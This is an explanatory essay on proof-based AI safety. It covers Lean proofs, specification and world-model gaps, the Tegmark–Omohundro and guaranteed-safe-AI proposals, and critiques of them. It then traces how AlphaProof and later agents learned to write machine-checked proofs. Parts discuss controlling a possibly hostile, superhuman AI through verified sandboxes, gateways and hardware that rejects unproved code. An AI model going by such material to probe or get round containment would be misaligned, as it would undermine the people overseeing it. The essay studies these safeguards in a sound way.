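# How AI theorem proving has changed researchers' views of proof-based AI safety

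## What does a machine-checked proof show, and what would proving an AI safe require?

Proof-based AI safety aims to give AI systems safety guarantees backed by mathematical proofs that a computer can check. It uses formal methods, the branch of computer science that develops mathematical techniques for stating and proving what software or hardware does. For decades the most obvious obstacle was labour, because people wrote the proofs largely by hand. The few large verification projects that succeeded were very expensive. Since 2024 AI systems have learned to write such proofs, first for competition problems and later for open conjectures and properties of working software. This has reopened an old disagreement about whether proofs could ever make AI safe. How much the new abilities affect that disagreement depends on what a proof covers.

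### A theorem in one line

A proof assistant is software in which people write proofs as code and a computer checks every step. Rocq and Isabelle are two well-known examples. Mathematicians mostly use Lean, which Leonardo de Moura launched at Microsoft Research in 2013. Here is a complete Lean theorem, adapted from Lean's own textbook:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := And.intro h.right h.left
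```

Everything to the left of `:=` is the statement. It means that for any two propositions p and q, if h is a proof of "p and q", then "q and p" is true. The proof is to the right. `h.right` extracts a proof of q from h, `h.left` extracts a proof of p, and `And.intro` combines them in that order into a proof of "q and p".

Lean can check this because it treats each proposition as a type, in the programmer's sense. "Whole number" and "text" are types, and many programming languages reject a program that puts text where a whole number belongs. In Lean, `q ∧ p` is the type of proofs of "q and p". Lean checks the theorem by working out the type of the expression on the right and comparing it with the type that the statement requires. Here they match. If `h.left` came before `h.right`, the expression would have the type `p ∧ q`, and Lean would reject it.

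The kernel is the small core of a proof assistant that accepts or rejects each proof. People rarely write out longer proofs in full. They write a script of high-level commands, which the software expands into a low-level proof object. Paulson (2022) distinguishes the script from the object in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* because an independent checker needs only the object.

The Lean reference manual states plainly that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that the statement is the one its author intended. This hardly matters for a theorem as short as the one above, but it matters a good deal for software. A specification is a precise statement of what a system must do, or must never do, and formal verification means proving that the system meets it. Suppose a programmer specifies a sorting program by requiring only that its output be in ascending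 order. A program that discards its input and returns an empty list meets that specification, and a proof assistant will accept a proof that it does. The programmer forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

A proof also rests on assumptions, some of which are visible inside the proof assistant. Lean lets a user declare any claim as an axiom, even a contradiction, from which the textbook derives 1 = 0. A single command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, so a reader can quickly catch an axiom like this.

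Assumptions about the physical world are harder to list. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023), a proposal for controlling advanced AI, gives the example of a lock that opens if and only if someone uses the correct key. If a short program controlled the lock, an engineer could prove in Lean that the program outputs "open" only when the code entered equals the code stored. To conclude that a thief cannot get in, she must also assume that the chip executes the program as the programming language's definition prescribes, that nobody can work out the stored code by measuring the chip's power consumption, and that the door will not come off its hinges. A proof's world model is the formal description of hardware, software or physical surroundings that the proof assumes. The engineer can add the chip to her world model and prove something stronger, but she cannot prove that the model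 matches the actual chip, which requires measurement and testing. The newsletter *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?* (2025) calls this problem the "world-spec gap". Its standard example is the side-channel attack, in which an intruder exploits a physical leak, such as timing or power use, that the formal description left out.

A claim that someone has "proved a system safe" can be wrong even when the proof is correct, because the statement proved may not capture what "safe" means, or the world model may be inaccurate.

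### Why finding is hard and checking is easy

Tegmark and Omohundro describe writing a proof as a search problem. A proof is a string of symbols, and the number of candidate strings grows exponentially with their length. With only two choices for each symbol, there are 2^100 strings of length 100, or about 10^30, far too many for any computer to try one by one. But checking a given string takes a single pass. They cite a verifier for the proof system Metamath that is 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof.

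The same arithmetic suggests why machine learning might help. If a prover can guess a useful claim halfway between the assumptions and the conclusion, one search through 2^100 strings becomes two searches through 2^50 each, about 2 × 10^15 in all. Finding that claim is the difficult part, and there is no formula for it. But a bad guess only wastes time, since the checker will reject any false proof built on it.

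A proof assistant satisfies the de Bruijn criterion, named after the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn, when a small independent program can check its proofs. The program can be small even when the proof runs to several megabytes, as Paulson notes. A developer who writes as ammkrn explains in *What is the kernel?* that users can ignore any bugs in the software that searched for the proof and rely only on the kernel, the program that checks it. Lean's kernel is small enough that outsiders can write their own versions and use them to recheck the same proofs.

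Nobody therefore needs to trust a proof's author or understand how the author found it. All of proof-based AI safety depends on this. Even an unreliable or hostile AI system can supply the proof, and people can accept the result as long as the checker has no relevant faults and they wrote or read the statement being proved themselves. Lean's manual already groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with possibly malicious ones and prescribes stricter checks for them.

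Reading the formal statement is a separate skill, but mathematicians seem able to learn it quickly. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, reports that about ten hours of classes were enough for him to check with confidence that AI systems had formalized his research papers correctly. Formalization means rewriting ordinary mathematics, or ordinary requirements, in the language of a proof assistant. Taylor had already stated his theorems precisely on paper, and much of the mathematics he needed was defined in Mathlib, a library of two million lines, whereas no comparable library defines "harm".

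### Two proposals for provably safe AI

Tegmark, a physicist, and Omohundro, a computer scientist, assume an adversary that may be smarter than any human. However intelligent it becomes, they argue, it cannot prove a falsehood or do what is provably impossible. They therefore want powerful computers to run only proof-carrying code, which comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets its specification. The idea comes from George Necula's 1998 thesis. To make such code, someone must discover the algorithm, write the specification, write the code, and prove that the code meets the specification. Tegmark and Omohundro would have humans write the specification with AI assistance and let AI do much of the rest, but never let it write the proof checker. In 2023 they considered writing the code and proving that it meets the specification "the two really hard steps", and did not include writing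 the specification.

Hardware would enforce the scheme. Graphics processors, DNA synthesis machines, drones and chip factories would reject any code that arrived without a proof. The paper considers a terrorist group that uses AI to design and spread a virus, and places a proof requirement at every stage, from the design software to the drones. It acknowledges that a requirement such as "don't drive humanity extinct" is complex to specify and suggests beginning with easier ones, such as that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials.

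The most contentious part of the plan concerns neural networks, the large trained systems behind current AI. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the systems people finally deploy will generally not be neural networks, because the inner workings of language models look "far too messy" for formal verification. Instead, a network would learn how to do a task, and then an AI would write conventional code that does the same thing, or researchers would extract the algorithm from the network by mechanistic interpretability, the study of what computations happen inside it. They expect no loss of performance, arguing that neural networks are powerful because they learn easily, and that other software can run what they have learned just as efficiently. Whether anyone can extract the abilities of a large language model this way is an open question. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves worry that a system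 able to turn all its own black-box knowledge into code may already have to be as capable as a human, and so already dangerous. In a later talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) conjectured that the more intelligent a network is, the larger the share of its knowledge that can be extracted as code. If he is right, more capable systems would be easier to control in this respect.

The paper's subtitle calls this the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence, and Tegmark and Omohundro defend the word "only" with Gödel's completeness theorem. It establishes that if a claim holds in every situation that satisfies a set of axioms, then it has a proof from those axioms. Computers have finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, they reason, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful adversary may find it. This is right for a machine that the axioms describe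 completely. It is much less convincing when the axioms must also describe laboratories and people, because the violation may then occur only in an imaginary world that fits the axioms but differs from ours. In that case, the proof is missing because the axioms describe our world too loosely, and no adversary can exploit the violation.

In 2024 David Dalrymple and sixteen co-authors, including Tegmark and Omohundro, set out a more general framework called guaranteed safe AI, a family of approaches that share three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the outside world. The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces an auditable proof certificate that the AI satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

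For an AI that controls an insulin pump, the world model would consist of equations for how a patient's blood sugar responds to insulin, food and exercise, with ranges for whatever varies between patients. The safety specification might require that the chance of blood sugar falling below a dangerous level on any given day stay under one in a million. The verifier would have to show that the AI keeps to this limit for every patient the equations cover. In medicine, as in most physical settings, nobody can credibly prove that harm is impossible. The most anyone can hope for is a bound on its probability, which is why Dalrymple and his co-authors speak of quantitative guarantees. The bound holds only for patients the equations cover, and they may not cover a patient with an unusual metabolism.

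The framework is more cautious than the 2023 proposal because it explicitly makes every guarantee relative to a world model, and it does not rule out neural networks in the deployed system. It is no less ambitious about what someone must write down. When the framework appeared, Dalrymple was already leading the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, a British government research agency. The programme's current thesis (Ammann, 2026) aims more broadly to use AI to expand the speed, scale and scope of mathematical modelling and formal verification, since AI agents now write software far faster than anyone can verify it.

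### What the proof could be about

"Proving an AI safe" can refer to proofs about quite different objects, and people who argue about it do not always mean the same one.

One possible target for proof is the software around a model: the sandbox that confines it, the access controls on its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), and the gateway through which its messages pass. A typical specification is that no process inside the sandbox can open a network connection except through the gateway. Because the theorem is about conventional software, proving it doesn't require understanding how the model works. The newsletter *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?*, whose writer works on this kind of confinement, dropped its earlier title, "Progress in GSAI" (guaranteed safe AI), partly because the word "guarantee" does not suggest a set of imperfect defences layered on one another.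 RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes something similar for a whole building, with one-way data links and formally verified protocols between zones, to protect trained models from the most capable foreign states. Such proofs do not cover what a model does through the channels it is allowed to use, such as giving its user bad advice.

Another target for proof is the code that runs the model, meaning the programs, compilers and drivers that turn weights and a prompt into an output. A proof might show that the computation matches the network's mathematical definition, or that no input can corrupt the machine's memory and let an attacker take over. *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (RAND, 2026) examines how far formal methods could secure this layer. Specifications are comparatively easy to write because engineers already know what the code should compute. But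 verified code will still reproduce any harmful disposition encoded in the weights.

The remaining target is the model's own behaviour, which is probably what most people think of first. The theorem would be about the function that the trained weights compute. For a small network that steers a vehicle, an engineer can write down a claim such as "no sensor reading in this range produces a steering angle above ten degrees". For a language model that answers questions on any subject, nobody has a formal statement of "never helps to build a weapon" that captures what those words mean to a person. Even with such a statement, the proof would have to cover billions of weights whose joint workings researchers only partly understand. A guarantee in Dalrymple's sense would also need a world model, because harm happens in the world. Tegmark and Omohundro would avoid the problem by deploying something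 other than the network. Another option is to deploy the network without proving anything about it and verify each action it proposes, but the difficulty then is specifying which actions are safe.

### Two research communities

Formal-methods researchers usually come from logic, programming languages or hardware design. De Moura, for example, told ETAPS, a European group of software conferences, that he wrote his doctoral thesis on static analysis (deriving facts about a program without running it). In his first job he worked on model checkers, which search a system's possible states for violations of a rule, and he then worked on solvers, which decide whether a set of logical constraints can all be true at once. People with this training tend to ask first for the specification and then for the assumptions. They see testing as useful but weak evidence, since a single untested input can refute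 a claim about all inputs.

Machine-learning researchers train a system on data and judge it by its score on examples it has not seen. They may consider a method that succeeds 99 times in 100 a triumph, even if no one can yet explain why it works. This approach took hold in areas where specifications had failed. For example, it was easy to collect pictures of cats, even though no one could write down what makes a picture show a cat. AI safety researchers mostly study the same models with the same experimental methods, but they look for rare or deliberate failures that are hidden in an average score. Many of them value formal arguments, and many doubt that the properties they care about can be stated formally at all.

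Many people belong to both communities. A seminar at the NII Shonan Meeting centre in Japan brought together specialists in AI, formal methods and software engineering to plan joint research on machines such as self-driving cars and drones. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Clark Barrett, who builds logical solvers, co-wrote the 2024 framework with Christian Szegedy and others. Szegedy became known for neural networks that recognize images, then moved to autoformalization, the use of AI to translate ordinary mathematics into the language of a proof assistant.

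## Why did many researchers doubt proof-based AI safety in 2024?

By 2024 researchers had two reasons to doubt that proofs could make AI safe. The first was that proofs took a lot of work to write. The second was that even if a computer could easily prove any true statement, someone would still have to decide what to prove and whether the proof's model of the world was accurate. Both reasons were part of an objection that computer scientists had been arguing about since 1979.

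### An objection from 1979

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, predicted that program verification was "bound to fail". They argued that a theorem becomes credible through a social process, much more than through the logic on the page. A mathematician explains the proof to a colleague, circulates a draft and submits it to referees. If the theorem is interesting, other people restate it, generalize it and use it in their own work. This process exposes errors, though sometimes slowly. Kempe published a proof of the four-colour conjecture in 1879, and Heawood found the fatal flaw eleven years later. In their view, people can't gradually come to trust a program verification in this way, because it is a long and tedious formal deduction that nobody wants to hear about in the hallway or really reads.

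They also thought that programs were poorly suited to proof. Unlike a theorem, a working program changes constantly, and they saw no reason to expect a modified version to be easier to verify than the original. Real programs also need complicated specifications, whereas mathematicians value short statements.

Proof assistants weaken the complaint about reading, because people can scrutinize one small kernel instead of every proof. They must still read the specification and argue about it, and if the specification is itself unreadable, the 1979 worry returns in full. De Millo and colleagues applied their conclusion to verifications "no matter how obtained", so cheap proofs alone would not have satisfied them. (De Millo and Lipton returned to the subject in a 2026 paper.)

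The computer scientist Leslie Lamport replied to them in 1979 with his *Letter to the Editor*. He later said that they had made excellent observations but drawn the wrong conclusions. His main complaint was that they had compared a reasonable style of engineering that ignores verification with an unrealistic idea of verification that only its most naive proponents held, though he admitted that there had been quite a few of these.

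### What verification cost

Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London, attributes the limited influence of formal methods to four problems of scale, which concern proofs, algorithms, tools and teams. He worked mainly on formal methods from 2003 to 2015, then moved to fuzzing, which tests software with large numbers of random or semi-random inputs. He recalls that a colleague at Oxford, also in formal methods, once advised him, "if you want to have impact, change field". AI has recently made him hopeful about proofs again.

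The usual example of how much work proofs take is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that runs with full control of the hardware. It consists of 8,700 lines of C, and the team wrote about 165,000 lines of Isabelle, or 19 for each line of C, to prove that the code does what its specification requires. The proof covered 7,500 of the 8,700 lines, leaving out the code that starts the machine. Klein (2009) estimates that the proof took about 20 person-years, 11 for seL4 itself and 9 for tools and libraries, while design and coding took another 2.2. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, gives a total of about 25 person-years, including design and coding. Even counting only the 11 person-years spent on seL4 itself, the team verified roughly three lines of C per person per working day.

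The team did not consider this expensive. Klein expected a second, similar kernel to take 8 person-years, about twice the estimate for ordinary development with no assurance. Heiser compared seL4's $6 million cost with the $87 million that an industry rule of thumb gave for a high grade of security certification. Verification looked affordable compared with the most carefully certified software, but almost nobody develops software to that standard.

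Maintaining the proofs took more work than the size of a code change would suggest. When the team added a simple system call, adjusting the proof took less than a week. Another feature changed under 5% of the code but broke assumptions used in proofs throughout the kernel, and re-verification took about a person-year. De Millo and his co-authors had predicted this kind of problem thirty years earlier.

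CompCert, a verified compiler for C, has similar proportions. Donaldson counts 42,000 lines of Rocq (then called Coq), of which about 6,000 are the compiler, 4,000 define the meaning of the languages involved and 32,000 prove the compiler correct. He also cites an empirical study suggesting that the length of a proof grows with the square of the length of the statement, so doubling the length of a specification would quadruple the length of its proof. A person working on such a proof can never tell how close it is to being finished, because one small lemma may need extra machinery that every later theorem must accommodate.

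Automatic methods avoid most of this handwork but can require too much computation. A model checker must search a number of states that multiplies with each added component, so ten components with ten states each give ten billion combinations. Engineers can shrink the problem by discarding detail, but this causes false alarms. Tools that rely on logical solvers are also brittle. Renaming a variable can make a working proof fail, and engineers at Amazon Web Services have reported that such failures increased as their code grew and eventually delayed releases.

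Verification tools are also hard to apply to real programs. Researchers tend to develop a method on a toy language, while real programs use macros, several dialects of C, assembly code and elaborate build systems. Adapting the method to these takes work that universities give little credit for. Teams also need people skilled at writing proofs, which is hard to learn, and they struggle to divide a proof among themselves because the boundaries between its parts keep changing. One student joked about how many authors a paper by Donaldson's group had, given how short the program it verified was.

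These are problems of labour and computation, and a sufficiently good AI prover could ease most of them. It wouldn't need years of training in Isabelle, and it could redo a proof after every change. It would help less with the specification. Donaldson found writing specifications harder than Anthony Hall had suggested in 1990, when Hall called the mathematics of specification easy and said any practising engineer should know it.

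### Dickson and Omohundro on the physical world

Responding to Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 proposal and to the guaranteed safe AI framework, Dickson (2024) argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs would not provide strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats in the near term. He published the argument in August on LessWrong, a forum that many AI safety researchers read, and Omohundro replied at length in the comments.

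Dickson began by pointing out that nobody sells a drone with a proof that it cannot crash, although such a proof would be worth a great deal of money. The nearest example he could find was the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a formal tool to check the design of its landing computer against every legal input, but they proved nothing about the landing itself or about what would happen if a transistor failed. According to an analysis he cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of losing a Mars mission, so flawless software would still leave the other 80%.

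Omohundro accepted that the rarity of such proofs was some evidence against his view. But he expected that AI-powered attackers would make proofs necessary and that AI provers would be able to produce them. He also pointed out that engineers don't have to verify existing systems, since they can design new ones to be provable.

Dickson mainly argues that a proof is about symbols, and that we have only rough symbolic descriptions of most of the world. For example, the designers of a self-driving car cannot even say in advance how many people and vehicles will be around it. Omohundro replied that engineers have equations, tables and design rules that keep bridges standing for centuries, and that an AI could write those rules in Lean and prove that a new design follows them. Another commenter objected that the rules work because the people who follow them want the bridge to stand. A designer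 who wanted it to collapse could obey every rule and exploit whatever the rules leave out. Omohundro agreed that current engineering practice would probably not withstand a powerful adversary. This is a large concession, because the 2023 proposal assumes such an adversary throughout.

They also discussed the collapse of the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, which fell when a container ship lost power and struck it. A commenter asked how anyone could prove that the ship would keep its power. Proving this from basic physics is hopeless, and proving it from a circuit diagram is trivial only because power supplies in circuit diagrams never fail. Omohundro replied that nobody can prevent physical failures altogether, but designers can bound their probability and limit the damage. That is reasonable, but the failure rates used to calculate the bound have to come from measurement.

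Biology is even harder to model. Dickson argued that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body over years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered twenty minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need data on the body's starting state, and when Google researchers mapped a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, the data filled 1.4 petabytes. For chatbots, researchers lack a specification of safe behaviour as well as a model of the world. Whether an answer misinforms depends on who reads it and where they repeat it, and even a genuine photograph can mislead when someone shows it out of context.

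Omohundro had a good counterexample to the narrower claim that prediction requires simulation. If a weight of mass m hangs on a spring of stiffness k, its displacement x obeys mx″ = −kx, so its energy E = ½mv² + ½kx², where v is its speed, never changes. Since the first term cannot be negative, the weight can never move farther than √(2E/k) from its resting point. This limit can be proved without simulating the motion. The commenter he was answering doubted that large neural networks have any such convenient regularity. Omohundro agreed that intelligent systems are hard to predict in detail and said he would constrain them instead.

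His answer on DNA took the same form. He now described a synthesis machine that will not make any sequence without a digital signature from a body responsible for judging safety, and that erases its cryptographic keys if anyone tampers with it. Engineers can specify such a machine and prove useful things about it. But the proof would no longer show that a sequence is harmless, which the 2023 proposal had required, because people would make that judgment and the machine would enforce it.

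Dickson granted that AI would help find proofs, but he doubted that it would help in time with the modelling and specification that come first, on which experts had already spent millions of hours. Omohundro replied that several specialists expected AI systems to match a human PhD at theorem proving by 2026, which he believed would "open the floodgates" of safety applications. He added that autoformalization would turn manuals and scientific papers into formal models. Even if correct, the forecast about theorem proving concerned only proof-finding, where Dickson had already agreed that AI would help. Autoformalization is more relevant to his objection, but an engineering handbook translated into Lean would still lack any information missing from the original.

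The strongest objection in the discussion concerned only software. A commenter who favours proof-carrying code observed that a programmer can prove that her program will never run two motors in opposite directions. But to prove that it will never trigger an unknown bug in a database server elsewhere on the internet, she would have to specify every way in which a series of ordinary requests might disrupt any system it reaches. It may be feasible to prove that a program can resist attack, but proving that it threatens no other system requires a description of all those systems.

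Dickson's last argument was that a laboratory's staff could have a correct proof about a DNA synthesizer and still not know whether the synthesizer on their bench matches the one in the proof. To rule out hidden changes and manufacturing defects, they would have to inspect it thoroughly and keep doing so. Someone using a chatbot over the internet is even less able to check. Omohundro relied on tamper-sensing hardware and trustworthy records of where components came from. Yet he also described Rowhammer, an attack that reads certain memory cells so often that neighbouring bits flip. Proofs about software normally assume that memory keeps what the program stores there, and under this attack it doesn't. Hardware that enforces proofs therefore needs its own accurate world model.

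By then Omohundro and Dickson agreed more than the post's title suggests. Omohundro described his aim as protecting infrastructure from AI attacks and denied that formal methods could deliver every safety property one might want. Dickson favoured verifying the code of powerful AI systems to remove bugs, but rejected the promise of guarantees about the physical world. He overstated that promise when he wrote that most advocates wanted failure rates of zero, since guaranteed safe AI requires a bound on the probability of harm. When a commenter pointed this out, he replied that a bound matters little unless it is very close to zero, because one failure could be catastrophic and an adversary would be looking for it.

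### Hatfield-Dodds on neural networks

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a tool that tests Python programs by searching for inputs that break a stated property. By his estimate, about a million developers use it. In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he supported formal verification as one part of a portfolio of safety work, but he thought many papers overstated what it could do.

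His most technical objection concerns model weights. Even a small language model has a few billion of them, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Researchers sometimes simplify the task by treating the weights as real numbers, but computers store them as floating-point numbers, which are rounded. In most programming languages, for example, 0.1 + 0.2 does not exactly equal 0.3. A proof about ideal arithmetic may therefore not apply to the model that people run. A stronger prover can handle a larger model, and a more laborious proof can account for the rounding. But a programmer can usually explain why her code works, which gives the proof its outline, and nobody can yet give such an explanation for a language model.

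Hatfield-Dodds also argued that a world model only moves the difficulty, because advocates must still convince him that the model matches reality. He would rather they spent the time asking directly what could go wrong and why. This seems to dismiss formal models a little too quickly, since writing assumptions down formally makes them easier to criticize, even though it does not make them true. His objection about DNA was stronger. He thought Tegmark and Omohundro were asking for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

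He liked the idea of using AI to write verified software, but not as a replacement for general-purpose AI. He did not expect explicit programs to match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, whereas Tegmark and Omohundro hoped to extract a network's abilities as code without loss. He also thought someone would turn a safe tool into an agent by asking it which action to take next, connecting the answer to a robot and running the process in a loop.

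### A survey of 53 experts

These arguments come from a few people who chose to share their views. The closest thing to a count is *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan et al., 2025), which invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical work on AI reliability and security. Fifty-three did so between December 2024 and March 2025. They each chose the broad categories that matched their expertise and rated areas within them on a five-point scale. They rated importance by whether solving an area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. They rated tractability by whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. *Expert Survey* multiplied the average scores for importance and tractability to rank the 76 areas that had at least three ratings on both questions.

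"Formal verification of AI systems" ranked 54th, with 3.82 for importance and 3.09 for tractability from eleven raters. "Building verifiable and robust AI architectures", which includes guaranteed safe AI, ranked 45th, with 3.92 and 3.33 from twelve raters. Monitoring of AI agents ranked fourth, with 4.67 and 4.22 from nine raters. On this scale 3 is neutral and 4 is agreement, so the typical respondent thought verification would matter if it worked but was unsure whether funding would advance it much.

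Raters disagreed more about verifiable architectures than about any other area O'Brien and colleagues scored, with a standard deviation of about 1.7 points for tractability. Some evidently thought the work very promising and others nearly hopeless, which the averages don't show. With eleven or twelve people per area, one or two different respondents could have moved either average noticeably, and people who choose to rate provable safety may well think better of it than their colleagues do. The ratings also came without reasons, so a low score for tractability could reflect how much work proofs take or the lack of anything suitable to prove.

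### Which doubts depend on the cost of proof

If proofs had taken no effort to produce in 2024, most of the complaints about projects like seL4 would no longer have applied, but most of Dickson's would have remained. Some other doubts would have been only partly resolved. For example, a proof assistant's kernel can check a proof that no person would read, but people still have to read the specification.

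| Doubt | Raised by | What it is about | Would cheap proofs answer it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can read a long verification, so nobody comes to trust it | De Millo and colleagues | Proof cost, specification | Partly |
| Programs change, and people must redo the proofs | De Millo and colleagues | Proof cost | Largely |
| Real programs need complicated specifications | De Millo and colleagues | Specification | No |
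| Proofs are many times longer than the code | Donaldson | Proof cost | Yes |
| Automatic methods run out of computing power or break after small edits | Donaldson | Proof cost | Largely |
| Tools cannot cope with real programming languages | Donaldson | Proof cost | Partly |
| Few people have the skills, and teams cannot easily divide the work | Donaldson | Proof cost | Largely |
| A proof about symbols does not settle what happens physically | Dickson | World model | No |
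| Nobody can model or measure a human body in enough detail | Dickson | World model | No |
| Nobody can define misinformation precisely | Dickson | Specification | No |
| AI will help too late with modelling and specification | Dickson | Specification, world model | No |
| Users cannot tell whether a machine is the one in the proof | Dickson | World model | No |
| Nobody can list every way a program might harm other systems | A commenter on Dickson's post | Specification, world model | No |
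| Model weights are too numerous and too poorly understood | Hatfield-Dodds | Neural networks, proof cost | Partly |
| Explicit software will not match what neural networks learn | Hatfield-Dodds | Neural networks | No |
| People will turn verified tools into agents | Hatfield-Dodds | Specification | No |

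## How did AI learn to write machine-checked proofs?

On 25 July 2024, a few weeks before Dickson published his objections, Google DeepMind (2024) announced that two of its AI systems had together solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the best-known contest for school students. One of them, AlphaProof, wrote its solutions in Lean. It had learned to do this mostly by trial and error, using Lean to check its attempts. Developers have since dropped much of AlphaProof's design, but they still rely on a checker that accepts or rejects each attempt.

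### Proving as a game for one player

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act and reinforcing the actions that earn a reward. DeepMind had used it to train AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe how they turned Lean into a similar game.

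The position in this game is Lean's current list of known facts and unproved goals. A move is a tactic, a command that changes the list. Suppose the theorem is that for every whole number n there is a prime larger than n. A good early move is to introduce p, the smallest prime factor of n! + 1, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. The remaining goal is to show that p is larger than n. If it were not, p would divide both n! and n! + 1, so it would divide their difference, 1, which no prime does. Lean rejects any tactic that does not apply to the current position. Once no goals remain, Lean checks the whole proof again.

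AlphaProof loses one point for each tactic it uses, which encourages short proofs. When a tactic splits a goal into several parts, only the longest part counts towards the penalty. AlphaProof loses nine points if the parts take nine steps and one step, but only five if they take five steps each, although the total is ten steps in both cases. This encourages it to look for intermediate claims near the middle of a proof, which save the most searching.

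A neural network with 3 billion parameters reads each position as text, suggests tactics and estimates how many steps remain. A search program uses these suggestions and estimates to explore a tree of positions. At each position s it picks the tactic a with the highest value of the following formula, which omits one tuning setting:

Q(s,a) + c(s) · π(a|s) · √N(s) / (N(s,a) + 1)

Q(s,a) is high when few steps seem to remain after the tactic. It equals γ^(k−1), where k is the estimated number of remaining steps and γ is a constant below 1. If γ were 0.9, a tactic that seemed to leave three steps would score 0.81 and one that seemed to leave eleven would score about 0.35. The second term is a bonus that is large for tactics that the network rates as probable but the search has hardly tried, and it shrinks each time the search tries the tactic. In this term, π(a|s) is the probability that the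 network assigns to the tactic, N(s,a) is the number of times the search has tried it, N(s) is the number of tries for all tactics at that position, and c(s) controls the weight given to exploration.

When the search reaches the end of a branch, the network suggests new tactics, Lean tries them, and the search updates its estimates for every position along that branch. If several goals must all be proved, the search usually turns to the one that looks hardest, because proving the easy goals is wasted effort if the hard one turns out to be false.

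### Training on mistranslated problems

The network first learned from about 300 billion tokens (word fragments) of code and mathematical text, and then from 300,000 pairs of positions and tactics in Mathlib. This taught it to imitate human proofs. To improve beyond that, it needed far more formalized problems to practise on than people had written. So Hubert and colleagues trained a version of Gemini, Google's language model, to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. It translated each problem in several ways, eventually producing about 80 million formal statements.

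Many of the translations were wrong. Experts who examined translations of 50 typical olympiad problems judged 60% of them correct overall, but only a third of the combinatorics ones. The errors hardly mattered for training, because a mistranslated problem is still a precise mathematical statement, so AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove it and Lean could check the result. At the 2024 olympiad, the statements had to match the originals, so DeepMind had experts translate the problems by hand.

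During the main phase of training, a scheduler gave AlphaProof statements and chose at random whether it should try to prove or disprove each one. The scheduler gave priority to new statements and those that AlphaProof solved only some of the time, and it allowed more searching after failures. The network learned only from completed proofs and disproofs. This phase took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to running 4,000 of Google's TPU chips for 20 days. Translating the problems took another 100,000 TPU-days.

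For the hardest problems, AlphaProof trained further on the problem itself. Gemini wrote variants of it, such as special cases, generalizations and possible lemmas, and the process yielded hundreds of thousands per problem. AlphaProof then trained on these and the original until it found a proof or ran out of time. Hubert and colleagues call this test-time reinforcement learning. On past olympiad problems outside geometry, AlphaProof solved 33% with two minutes on one chip per problem, 44% with twelve hours of searching, and 58% with an average of 500 chip-days of extra training.

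At the 2024 olympiad, four of the five problems outside geometry required contestants to find an answer as well as prove it. Gemini proposed hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly refuted most of the wrong ones. AlphaProof then solved both algebra problems and the number theory problem, taking two to three days on each. One of these was the hardest problem of the year, which only five contestants solved. AlphaProof did not solve either combinatorics problem. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, bringing the total to 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold.

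Hubert and colleagues warned that olympiad problems use a fixed set of concepts, whereas research mathematicians constantly invent new ones. They also thought training on this scale was probably beyond most university groups. Within two years, mathematicians were formalizing research papers with ordinary AI subscriptions.

### From special provers to general agents

AlphaProof checks each step with Lean before choosing the next. In a simpler method, whole-proof generation, a language model writes the entire proof and then Lean checks it. Hubert and colleagues credit the Baldur system with pioneering this method. Two later systems, Kimina-Prover and DeepSeek-Prover-V2, mix explanations in ordinary language with the Lean code, so the model can work out a plan as it writes. Both did well on school-level problems, but on a set of problems from the Putnam competition, a difficult contest for undergraduates,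 DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved only 5%, compared with 56% for AlphaProof.

Long proofs are easier to write in pieces. Lean has a placeholder, `sorry`, for a missing proof. A system can state two lemmas, leave both unproved with `sorry`, and have Lean confirm that a theorem follows from them. It can then work on each lemma separately, or give them to different agents. If one lemma turns out to be false, the system has to revise the plan but can keep whatever else it has proved.

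Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reported gold-medal scores of 35 out of 42 at the 2025 olympiad for general language models that wrote their proofs in English rather than Lean, so people had to mark them. Harmonic, a start-up, reported that its system Aristotle had proved five of the six problems in Lean. Later that year, another formal system, AxiomProver, solved eight of the twelve Putnam problems during the competition, according to Lean FRO, the organization that develops Lean.

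General models soon learned to use Lean as well. An agent built on one writes a Lean file, runs Lean, reads the error messages and edits the file until the errors are gone, much as it would with any other program. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, from the formal methods company Galois, describes an early trial of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The writer was surprised that it could complete many complex proof steps by itself, though it still needed him as a "project manager". Improvements in the general model's coding or mathematics can also improve the agent's proofs.

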